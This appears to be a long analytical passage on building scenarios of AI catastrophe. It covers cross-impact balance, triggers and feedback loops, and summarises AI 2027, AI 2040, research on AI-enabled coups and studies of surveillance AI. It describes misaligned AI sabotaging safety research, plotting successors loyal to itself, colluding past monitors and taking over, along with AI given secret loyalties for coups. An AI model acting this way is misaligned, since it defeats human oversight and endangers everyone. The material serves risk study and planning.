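Some of the classifications are debatable. Özcan and colleagues present The Cognitive Revolution as a largely happy ending, with a basic income in most countries and better health for nearly everyone. But AI systems run the economy at a scale people can't follow and no longer act only in human interests, and many citizens have partly withdrawn from civic life. Because this happens without a takeover, the scenario fits the definition of gradual disempowerment, even if life in it is pleasant.

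Silicon Blackmail comes closest to authoritarian capture. In it, three American companies hold about 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, they threaten to withdraw their services, and the EU gives in. They use the same threat against American states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending. Elections continue and civil liberties stay largely intact, so the companies can veto government decisions without governing. Whether that is capture depends on which decisions they can veto. If they can block only AI regulation, voters still control most of public life.

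The British scenarios contain a good deal of concentrated power. In Transformation Economy the two companies hold it, and in Take-Off the office describes "extreme power" in the hands of the American partnership. But Take-Off then turns to misaligned AI and the race with China, without exploring what the partnership's leaders might do with their power at home.

Surveillance hardly appears in the British set. The office mentions faster military surveillance in Open Frontier and, in its background evidence, reports that China uses AI for surveillance. In the other set, total surveillance appears only at the end of Loss of Control, where several AI systems build a joint successor that watches everyone and crushes resistance easily. The successor later leaves people in comfortable enclaves where life stagnates and the population dwindles. Both the surveillance and the stagnation result from an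 AI takeover. A ministry could therefore work through all fifteen futures without considering an elected government that builds a monitoring system its citizens can't escape.

### The missing driver

Capture and surveillance are scarce partly because neither driver list has an axis for the political regime, meaning whether those who govern, or who control the most powerful AI, have to answer to anyone. The British distribution axis and the Centre's "clear front-runner" come nearest, but they measure how many organisations have the best AI, not whether a court or parliament can overrule those organisations.

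The British Take-Off could have one version in which the US Congress can dismiss the heads of the partnership and judges can inspect what its AI systems do, and another in which neither is possible. Both versions would have the same six scores, so a consistency check would treat them as one future, and experts could not vote for one over the other. Authoritarian capture would then appear in the scenario only if somebody happened to write it into the narrative.

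An analyst can reasonably leave the regime out because it may result from the other drivers, and listing a result among the causes assumes part of the answer. The Centre would probably call a change of regime downstream. It also rejected the 2024 American presidential election for being upstream, because the election would matter mainly through its effects on factors such as export controls and the rivalry with China. A driver list can therefore omit politics both as a cause of the other drivers and as a result of them.

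An analyst can avoid the circularity by making the driver a starting condition: when AI first becomes able to replace most officials and soldiers, can courts, legislatures or voters still remove the people who command it? Neither answer would settle whether capture happens later. Another yes/no driver adds a moderate amount of work, since it turns 32 combinations into 64, but the existing rules will eliminate many of the new ones. The British office deliberately leaves UK policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. A driver about accountability in the leading AI countries would be compatible with that.

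### Adding a survey to the method

An earlier model relied more on outside experts. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) divided AI risk into a hierarchy of components and surveyed public- and private-sector specialists about likelihood and impact. Respondents were more uncertain about a scenario with one powerful AI agent, confident in environments with many agents, and more concerned about alignment failures and influence-seeking AI systems.

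*Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, which appears to be the project's call for participants, lists 13 dimensions with a total of 43 possible conditions, and 129 tentative indicators for monitoring. The survey form, *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, offers three or four conditions for each dimension, such as different speeds of AI takeoff. The total of 43 would fit nine dimensions with three conditions each and four dimensions with four each, which would allow 3⁹ × 4⁴, or about five million, combinations. *AI Alternative Futures*, apparently a post about the same work, says the survey rankings would form the basis of the morphological model. Analysts could then sort the combinations by likelihood and by effect on risk, whereas the British office had used a vote.

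This makes the selection less dependent on a small team's taste. But rating each condition separately doesn't show which conditions are likely to occur together. Experts may consider rapid AI progress and close international cooperation each likely, but doubt that both would occur in the same world. To capture that, the analyst has to ask how the drivers affect each other.

### Cross-impact balance

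Two conditions may coexist for a time even though other forces are pushing one of them to change. *Cross-impact balance* accounts for these forces. The analyst scores how strongly each driver pushes every other driver towards a given value, then adds up the scores. The analyst keeps a combination only if every driver already has the value that the others push it towards.

This invented example has three drivers: whether few or many organisations own the most capable AI, whether the world is in an AI-related crisis, and whether oversight is weak or strong. A positive score means a push towards the condition at the top of the column, and a negative score means a push towards its opposite.

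| Present condition | Towards few owners | Towards crisis | Towards weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few owners | – | −1 | +1 |
| Many owners | – | +1 | −1 |
| Crisis | +2 | – | +2 |
| No crisis | −1 | – | −2 |
| Weak oversight | +1 | +2 | – |
| Strong oversight | −1 | −2 | – |

Each score represents a claim about the world. A crisis strongly favours having few owners (+2), perhaps because governments place AI under emergency control. Having many owners slightly favours a crisis (+1), because there are more systems to secure.

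Suppose there are many owners, a crisis and weak oversight. The crisis contributes 2 to the push towards few owners and the weak oversight contributes 1, for a total of 3. Ownership should therefore become concentrated, which contradicts the assumption of many owners, so the combination is inconsistent. The same calculation for all eight combinations gives the following results, where a total of zero is compatible with either value of a driver.

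| Owners | Crisis | Oversight | Push towards few | Push towards crisis | Push towards weak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Yes | Weak | +3 | +1 | +3 | Supports itself |
| Few | Yes | Strong | +1 | −3 | +3 | Crisis ends, oversight weakens |
| Few | No | Weak | 0 | +1 | −1 | Crisis begins, oversight strengthens |
| Few | No | Strong | −2 | −3 | −1 | Ownership spreads |
| Many | Yes | Weak | +3 | +3 | +1 | Ownership concentrates |
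| Many | Yes | Strong | +1 | −1 | +1 | All three change |
| Many | No | Weak | 0 | +3 | −3 | Crisis begins, oversight strengthens |
| Many | No | Strong | −2 | −1 | −3 | Supports itself |

Only two of the eight combinations remain. One has few owners, a crisis and weak oversight, which favors authoritarian capture. The other has many owners, no crisis and strong oversight. Checking only for contradictions would have kept all eight, because no two conditions from different drivers rule each other out.

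Combinations that fail the consistency check can still occur, but they should soon change. With many owners, a crisis and weak oversight, only ownership is inconsistent with the other conditions, and once it concentrates, the world reaches the dangerous stable combination. An analyst can use that sequence as the outline of a pathway. The dangerous combination is also hard to leave because its three conditions sustain each other, which is how a lock-in would look in this kind of model.

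Supporters of a single, closely guarded AI project might hope for few owners, no crisis and strong oversight. In the example this combination is inconsistent, because strong oversight and the absence of a crisis both encourage new owners. But suppose strong oversight works through licences that only a few companies can obtain, so its push towards few owners is +1 instead of −1. The sum for ownership is then zero, so this combination becomes one of three consistent ones out of eight. This combination resembles the published scenario Licensed Utopia, in which a treaty lets a few audited companies develop very advanced AI. One score can decide whether such a scenario is consistent, so an analyst should report which results depend on a single disputed number.

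The scores are often hard to settle. The Government Office for Science expects weak international cooperation to make AI less secure, but it also notes that insecure AI could bring countries together. In Augmented Growth, early incidents lead countries to cooperate. One analyst could reasonably score the effect of insecurity on cooperation as +2 and another as −2. Running the model with both scores is then better than averaging them to zero, which would treat a strong effect of unknown direction as no effect.

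### When two axes are enough

A *two-axis matrix* is much quicker, and a team can finish one in an afternoon. The team chooses the two uncertainties it considers most important, draws them as crossing axes, and writes one scenario for each quadrant. Everyone can see how the futures relate to each other.

The matrix yields at most four futures, too few to cover each of the five bad outcomes separately, let alone include a good future for comparison. It also leaves out every other driver. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios with only two variables, the speed of AI progress and how far a single actor dominates development. These variables help orient readers, but generating the scenarios from them alone would have missed important differences. For example, The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control share the same fast progress and the same competing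 developers until 2030, then diverge depending on whether the AI systems were ever truly aligned.

A small team might still reasonably start with a matrix. For each quarter of the matrix, it can ask which of the five outcomes could happen there and what else would have to be true for each one. If a dictatorship and a well-run democracy could both happen in the same quarter, the condition that decides between them is the next driver to add.

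## Writing pathways that turn on a sudden event

After choosing a consistent combination of drivers, such as few owners, a crisis and weak oversight, analysts still need to write a pathway that leads to it. This is easiest when the pathway depends on a *trigger*, an event or crossed threshold that puts the world on one pathway rather than another. A trigger can lead to loss of control or to authoritarian capture, and both can start from the same AI system.

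### Hazard, event and consequence

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models each pathway as a chain with three main parts. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, an *event* is a change in circumstances that releases it, and a *consequence* is the result. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model that can help design dangerous organisms, the event is the release of one, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The hazard need not be bad in itself, since the same model could help medical researchers. Chin draws the steps between these parts as a flowchart and looks for places to intervene, either early in the chain, by restricting what the model can do, or later, by limiting the damage.

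Chin writes six such chains, including these three:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | A model that can attack computer systems | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or relations between states |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI makes biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable international situation | Almost anything | Conflict and war |

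Knowing the triggering event helps a planner a lot in some of these pathways and very little in others. Defenders can prepare for a cyberattack. But if almost anything could start a war, there is little point in guarding against one particular trigger, and Chin recommends managing relations between countries instead.

By the time of the event in the loss-of-control chain, a superintelligent AI is building weapons, and people probably can't do much about it. Chin notes that people who argue that AI could take over suddenly rarely describe the physical steps, because they treat catastrophe as the default result of building a misaligned superintelligence. Most of the safeguards therefore come earlier in the chain, such as halting development when models come close to automating dangerous amounts of AI research. To find out who could order that halt and how long they would have, the analyst needs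 to add two entries to the chain: the trigger and the *point of no return*, after which nobody can realistically change the outcome.

Chin's historical parallel for a sudden AI takeover is the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. His coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 per cent only six months earlier. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule and led to 17 years of dictatorship. Chin chose it because a powerful group with different goals coordinated in secret and then quickly took over an established system. That description fits an AI-assisted coup by people at least as well as it fits a takeover by AI. Yet none of the six chains covers such a coup, and Chin mentions authoritarian control in only one sentence, as a risk that resembles biological attack.

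### Where to place a branch point

A *branch point* is the moment when scenarios that begin the same way diverge. It can be a decision, an accident, a discovery, or a fact that nobody in the story knows. The Centre for Future Generations used a hidden fact, the AI's true alignment, to separate the scenarios The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control. This kind of branch point shows readers what they would want to find out, but it doesn't give them anything to decide.

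If the scenarios are meant to help decision-makers, a decision is usually the better place to branch. Everything before it should be identical in both versions, and the people making it should have believable reasons to choose either way, given what they know. If the writer has to change the earlier story to explain the different choice, the scenarios diverged before the decision. The decision also has to come before the point of no return, which may be long before anything visibly goes wrong.

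### Loss of control in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known AI scenario with this structure. It has one beginning and two endings, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team, which publishes as the AI Futures Project, chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year for AGI in their forecasts at the time, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

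The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, an AI system better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training was for honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that training couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that merely looked honest. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and it treats the company's written rules as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

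The safety team finds suspicious but inconclusive evidence about Agent-4. When the team adds random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that read the system's internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

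In October 2027 the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The two futures diverge because two members vote differently, on the same evidence and under the same pressure from China.

This is how the *race ending* goes on from there, with the last chances to change course:

| Date | What happens | What might still have stopped it |
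|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Two votes |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and OpenBrain deploys it internally; the US President turns down a Chinese offer to pause | A treaty; monitoring systems that were neither obsolete nor colluding |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 becomes an adviser to powerful officials | Switching it off, which people could probably still do |
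| 2028 | The armed forces adopt Agent-5, and AI-run factories reach a million robots a month | Very little, since officials almost always accept its advice |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, under cover of a peace treaty | Almost nothing |
| Mid-2030 | The joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Nothing |

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The killing starts two and a half years later. In between, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people who warned about AI are mocked. An analyst who treated the attack as the trigger would look for warning signs in 2030, when life is better than ever and people can no longer resist. By the definition used here, humanity had lost control before 2028, and this would be true even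 if the AI had let everyone live.

The *slowdown ending* requires much more than two changed votes. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, giving it about five times the expertise it had before. They question isolated earlier copies of Agent-4, whose contradictory lies finally convince the leadership to shut the system down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned and speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but it can't plot unnoticed. Within about two months the researchers have an aligned successor whose reasoning is also readable.

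The writers produced the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what seemed most plausible next. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely route from the same branch point to a future in which people stay in control. That is a reasonable way to find such a route, but having one ending of each kind doesn't mean the two are equally likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

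The slowdown ending has further points where the story could branch but doesn't. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligent system, Safer-4, and its researchers can't really check whether it is aligned, because AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the safety argument. Some of the researchers beg for more time and don't get it. This is much like the decision of October 2027, except that the committee continues to be lucky. A third ending, in which the company slows down and loses control anyway, could start here without any change to the earlier story.

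The scenario could also branch earlier, because Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 at all. In that case there would be no memo, leak or vote, and the race ending would follow without anyone having chosen it.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shows how much depends on the shared beginning. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind, whereas *AI 2027* put the rest of the field three to nine months behind. It also changes what happens to Agent-4 after OpenBrain discovers its misalignment. A different vote in the original story would not have captured either change.

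### Why the better ending leaves power with a few people

In the slowdown ending, AI stays under the control of a handful of people. To protect its lead while it works on safety, the US government closes the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. It does this under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The merged project answers to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

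Every member of the committee must approve any change to the AI's written rules. Members can also read each other's conversations with the most powerful models, so none of them can secretly get help in plotting against the rest. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to AI advice, some members out of principle and others because they fear a whistleblower.

But these are checks that members place on one another. The Vice President's opponent argues in the campaign that Congress should control the AI, and the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow. The government secretly uses the publicly released model to improve public opinion of AI. It also runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly targets real crime. By 2030 most countries have joined a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control.

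The slowdown ending is close to authoritarian capture, and it qualifies if voters could not take power away from the committee by electing a different president. Most people live very well because the committee wants them to, but if the members changed their minds, it is hard to see who would stop them. A footnote in *AI 2027* applies C. S. Lewis's term "conditioners", meaning those able to shape all later generations as they please, to the AIs in the race ending and the committee in the slowdown ending.

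The group prefers slowing down to racing, but it never presented the slowdown as a plan, and it says in an appendix that it doesn't endorse many of the choices in either branch. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) calls the committee's extreme power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending. The introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the two endings of *AI 2027* more bluntly, as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

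### How *AI 2040* reframes the dangers

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a scenario that recommends what governments should do and is not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to a summary by the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, the two countries agree in 2029 to pause developing new models while continuing to use existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. For the next five years it holds AI at roughly the level of top human experts, and from 2035 to 2039 it keeps that cap while researchers work out how to train honest AI and verify the result. Governments relax the limits only after that.

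In *AI 2027* the danger depended on one committee's vote about one misaligned system, whereas in *AI 2040* the race itself is the danger and leads to several bad outcomes at once. 80,000 Hours summarises Kokotajlo's argument as five huge problems, including mass job loss, a third world war and AI that nobody can control. ITmedia reports that the group puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent and considers an oligarchy of dictators or technology executives possible even if alignment succeeds. Rivals who fear domination might also attack before the leader can deploy its superintelligence.

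The clearest change is in what happens to the companies. The slowdown ending gained time for safety work by merging them. *AI 2040* also gains time, but Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it spreads power across more companies and countries and forces AI labs to be more open.

A reader commenting under the group's announcement argued that the American government has strong political reasons to take over the AI companies, and the legal means to do so, but couldn't find that possibility among the many the scenario considers. If it is missing, the omission is odd, because *AI 2027* had used the Defense Production Act for nearly that purpose. A pathway could begin with Plan A, a safety measure, and end in capture after a president nationalises the companies to enforce it.

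### Seizing power with AI

Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to help. Allende fell because the armed forces went along with their commanders. A seizure of power fails when enough people refuse, which has protected democracies even where the written law was weak.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, including in established democracies. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, a small group no longer has to persuade or frighten thousands of people into helping. The paper names three conditions that would make a coup more likely. First, institutions might deploy AI systems that are loyal to the person in charge rather than to the law. Second, AI systems might have *secret loyalties*, because someone has trained them to serve that person while appearing to serve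 everyone. Third, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development than the AI available to anyone who might resist them.

An appendix to *AI 2027* describes two broad routes, the first of which is military. Once robot forces are stronger than human ones, power depends on who commands the AI and much less on what human soldiers are willing to fight for. A president could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. That would be most dangerous if developers had trained the systems heavily to follow orders but only half-heartedly to follow the law, and if the armed forces deployed them in a hurry.

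The other route is political and might not involve any violence. A leader replaces subordinates with loyal AI, which also gives the leader better strategic advice than any opponent has. Elections may continue, but the AI either fakes them or manages public opinion well enough to make faking them unnecessary. Afterwards the new rulers could rely on AI for security, including surveillance of opponents, and could discard even the people who had helped them. Their power would then be locked in, because they would no longer depend on supporters who could turn against them.

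The slowdown ending includes a near miss in November 2027, when some of the people around OpenBrain fantasise about taking over the world but nobody acts. Some can't bring themselves to do it. Others worry that their allies would back out, that the AI would betray them, or that they would have to deceive the safety researchers who are trying to save their lives. A secret loyalty would also be much harder to hide in the new models, because they reason in readable English.

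Most of these obstacles exist because plotters have long depended on other people, and they weaken as AI does more of the work. Readable AI reasoning is a different kind of obstacle. It was introduced to catch AI with goals of its own, but it also helps against human plotters, because anyone who can detect misaligned thoughts can also detect hidden loyalties.

### Would it work?

One objection is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly and are especially careful about systems that can use force without a human decision. That seems right in peacetime. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between countries could push armed forces to move faster than they would like. In the race ending, for example, American commanders set aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop because they believe China is doing the same. Davidson and colleagues also argue that a coup doesn't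 require control of a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

The political route also depends much less on robots, so slow military procurement doesn't block it. I still expect slow adoption to help a good deal, because it gives legislatures and courts years to ask whom the systems obey.

Another objection is that rivals will have similar AI, so nobody could get far enough ahead to seize power. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the rivals are and where they are. If AI makes a year's progress every week, a competitor one month behind is a much better safeguard than one nine months behind. A foreign competitor may deter an attack abroad but can do little about a coup at home. Domestic competitors can disappear, as five do in the slowdown ending when the government merges their projects into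 OpenBrain.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, accepts that such abilities spread quickly but argues that this isn't reassuring. As they reach other companies and eventually freely available models, smaller groups can disrupt a country's politics at an opportune moment. This supports a narrower conclusion than the one about dictatorship, because a group that can paralyse a government for a week can't necessarily govern afterwards. Still, analysts should assume that the spread of powerful AI to many organisations lowers the risk of one kind of coup and perhaps raises the risk of another.

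A further objection is that developers who can make AI obey reliably can presumably also train it to refuse to take part in a coup. This may be the best safeguard available, but it helps only if the people who control the training want the AI to refuse them. Training the AI to refuse works better when outsiders can inspect the training and test the finished system for hidden loyalties.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters have to trust the AI to act for them, and they can't easily use people to watch it at the same time. A pathway can therefore start as a seizure of power and end as loss of control. The analyst would classify it as loss of control, under the rule for futures with features of both, but should keep the attempted coup in the chain of events, because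 safeguards against coups would have prevented it.

### One system, different masters

The two pathways need much the same technology. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti, in a taxonomy of expert views on advanced AI, distinguish a *dominance* doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build it can easily overcome everyone else's defences, from an *extinction* doctrine, which holds that humanity will probably lose control of it. *AI National Security Scenarios* likewise lists global tyranny under a single unconstrained actor separately from a rogue superintelligence. People who hold different doctrines can agree about how powerful AI will become and still disagree about who, if anyone, will control it.

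Using Safer-4 as a test case, a writer can keep its abilities as they are in April 2028 and change only whom it obeys. If it secretly pursues its own goals, the result is loss of control. If it secretly obeys one executive, that person can take power from the rest of the committee and from everyone else. If it obeys the whole committee, a small group rules, and its members restrain each other while they disagree. If it follows the law and refuses unlawful orders from anyone, including the President, power stays with those who can change the law. This last version is safer only while legislatures and courts remain independent, because a group that captured them could change what the AI regards as lawful.

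A test of Safer-4's abilities would give the same result in all four cases. Alignment research could rule out the first case and leave the other three open.

| | Sudden loss of control | Seizure of power with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An AI system with goals that people did not choose | A political leader, company executive, military commander or small group |
| Precondition | AI does most AI research, and people can't verify its goals | AI can replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have needed |
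| Trigger | Developers keep using a suspect system, or let it design its successor | Somebody gains personal command of powerful AI, openly or through secret loyalties |
| Warning time | About three months in the race ending; possibly none if the AI hides its goals well | Perhaps years while institutions automate; possibly none if the loyalties are secret |
| Point of no return | People can no longer switch the AI off | The group no longer needs anyone who might refuse, and nobody outside it can countermand its orders |
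| Safeguard | Readable reasoning, reliable alignment methods and the authority to halt on suspicion | AI that refuses unlawful orders, outside audits for hidden loyalties and divided command |

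## Writing pathways that build up slowly

A surveillance state, stagnation and gradual disempowerment can all develop without a coup, a vote or any other single event to trigger them. Instead of a trigger, the writer of such a pathway needs a *feedback loop*, in which a change causes more of the same change, and a *threshold*, beyond which the change can't be reversed.

The writer also has to say how strong the loop is. Suppose a city installs 100 cameras, and the arrests that follow persuade officials to buy 50 more, which lead to another 25, and so on. The total never passes 200. If each round of buying is 90 per cent as large as the one before, the city ends up with about 1,000 cameras. If each round is larger than the last, the number grows until the money runs out or somebody stops it. Surveillance leads to more surveillance in all three cases, so readers can't tell from that alone where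 the city ends up.

### How unrest can pay for better surveillance

One pathway to a surveillance state begins when officials respond to protests by buying monitoring technology. The suppliers use the money and police data they gain to develop better AI, which makes monitoring more attractive. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this loop on facial recognition in China. It combined news-based records of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other public security bodies bought from makers of facial recognition software. In August 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

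Unrest does seem to increase demand for police AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), its purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, and the effect faded later, so the police were apparently reacting to events rather than following an existing plan. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

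It is harder to find out whether the technology works. Police buy most of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used local weather, such as thunder, which affected whether people in a prefecture protested when others were protesting elsewhere in China. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect. Where police had built up both AI and cameras, the reduction was about half.

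Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which makes it less likely that the result arises simply because well-run cities have both more technology and fewer protests. The estimate for AI alone is somewhat uncertain, because two of its four versions are statistically significant only at a lenient threshold.

The study also found that when a company got its first police contract soon after above-median unrest, it then released about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent, including products for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

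If AI reduces unrest, the police have less reason to buy more of it, so this loop partly limits itself. But they are unlikely to take down the equipment when the protests end, and the industry that supplied it is now stronger and looking for customers. The evidence therefore fits a ratchet better than a runaway process. Each wave of unrest raises the level of monitoring, and calm probably doesn't lower it much. The writer can't calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying the study's two results, because one concerns new purchases in a single quarter and the other concerns everything the police had bought up to then.

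Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for the country's success in AI. They add that the loop isn't inevitable, because innovators who fear that an autocrat will seize their property may invest less.

The threshold remains uncertain. Reducing the effect of the weather by a quarter is a long way from making organised dissent impractical. Fewer recorded protests could also mean that dissent moved somewhere less visible. The data end before AI could read and summarise private messages in bulk, which may matter more to people planning a protest than street cameras do.

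### What happens outside China

China already had an autocratic government, so its purchases can't show whether the same technology would turn a democracy into an autocracy. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which sellers from 36 countries supplied surveillance AI to buyers in 136. Chinese sellers made 250 of the deals and American sellers 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import the technology, relative to their other high-tech imports, and they were especially likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies weren't more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their electoral institutions didn't deteriorate when they bought Chinese systems.

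In autocracies and weak democracies, these imports did coincide with declining institutions. In an article on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, the researchers interpret both as products of a regime's attempt to gain more control, so a scenario in which the cameras cause the decline would not match their interpretation. If they are right, an export ban might reduce the number of cameras without stopping the attempt. The article also reports suggestive evidence that countries importing a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest are less likely to become mature democracies later.

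The loop is also different in an importing country. The protests and cameras are still there, but the money goes to a company abroad, so local unrest does little for the local AI industry. A writer who applies the Chinese loop to, say, a small autocracy without AI companies has to explain who improves the technology.

For a mature democracy, the writer needs a different cause. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes authoritarian practices cheaper, extends their reach and obscures who is accountable for them, but doesn't create them. It adds that governments of any kind can adopt these practices. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe AI surveillance as a major increase in states' power over individuals. They cite a 2019 AI Now Institute report, which found that public concern and new regulation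 had barely slowed the spread of facial recognition.

In one possible democratic pathway, an elected government links cameras, phone records and payment data after a terrorist attack. The system catches some real plotters, so voters approve of it, and the next government extends it to organised crime and then to violent protest. Activists start to avoid meetings and phone calls. Fewer people are then able to campaign against the system, which makes the next extension easier. The country crosses the threshold when opponents can no longer organise a campaign for repeal without being watched, even though elections continue. This loop does not depend on a growing AI industry, because it works by discouraging opposition.

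### Slower AI progress is not stagnation

Writers use "stagnation" or similar words for three different futures: a slowdown in AI, a permanent ban on development, and a society whose beliefs have stopped changing. The slowdown is the easiest to describe and the least worrying.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four trajectories without giving any of them a probability. One measure of each is the longest software task, in human working time, that the best AI could complete in at least half of its attempts by mid-2030. In "Progress Stalls" this is 4 hours, double the level of late 2025. In "Progress Slows", where each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than before, it is 2 days, and in "Progress Continues" it is 24 days. In "Progress Accelerates",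 AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks generally.

AI has already passed the level the OECD paper assumed for stalled progress in software. The paper was published in February 2026 but uses information only up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science reports that AI could complete 12-hour tasks by February 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level.

A stall could come from technical limits, a fall in investment, public caution or government policy. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Air travel still became cheaper and far more common later. Similarly, in the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI reaches technical limits but settles into useful, narrow applications, with smaller and cheaper models that run locally.

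The British scenario Slow Burn is less comfortable, but its troubles are mostly ordinary. A market correction in 2028 slows growth but does not cause a UK recession. AI helps to discover drugs and materials, while job losses fall mainly on junior staff. But some details belong to other pathways. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and therapy, and hostile states use AI agents to influence voters. The Government Office for Science warns in its outlook to 2040 that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. Slow Burn could therefore be the early stage of a pathway that ends in loss of control.

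### Can a ban become permanent?

A permanent ban on advanced technology is a more serious candidate for stagnation. People can fear this outcome simply because nobody could end the ban, even if they don't think life under it would be unpleasant.

They argue that a ban reinforces itself. To enforce it, governments need inspectors and some way to monitor powerful computers, which creates organisations with staff, budgets and a reason to say the danger hasn't diminished. Meanwhile, the researchers who might show that the technology had become safe retire or change fields, and training their successors may be illegal, so over time fewer people can argue competently for lifting the ban.

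Historical research on other technologies gives this fear some support. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that sunk costs, routines and the difficulty of coordinating a change often leave societies stuck with an arrangement, even one that was never technically superior. In Britain, a single law, the Gauge Act of 1846, settled the railway industry's conflict over track width.

Supporters of a pause answer that it would be reversible, unlike the release of a superintelligence that has escaped control, because a government can repeal a law. Published knowledge would survive the pause, and countries that expected to profit from AI would keep pressing to end it. The cap on AI in *AI 2040*, for instance, is temporary and leaves existing systems in use, so medicine and the economy can continue to develop.

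How easily a pause could be reversed depends a good deal on what happens when governments disagree. Suppose 20 governments have signed a treaty and, once the safety research succeeds, each has a 90 per cent chance of wanting to end the ban. If all 20 must agree to lift it, and they decide independently, there is a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance that they will. If the ban instead expires unless all 20 vote to renew it, it will almost certainly end. Real governments influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but the two rules would probably still lead to very different chances of the ban ending.

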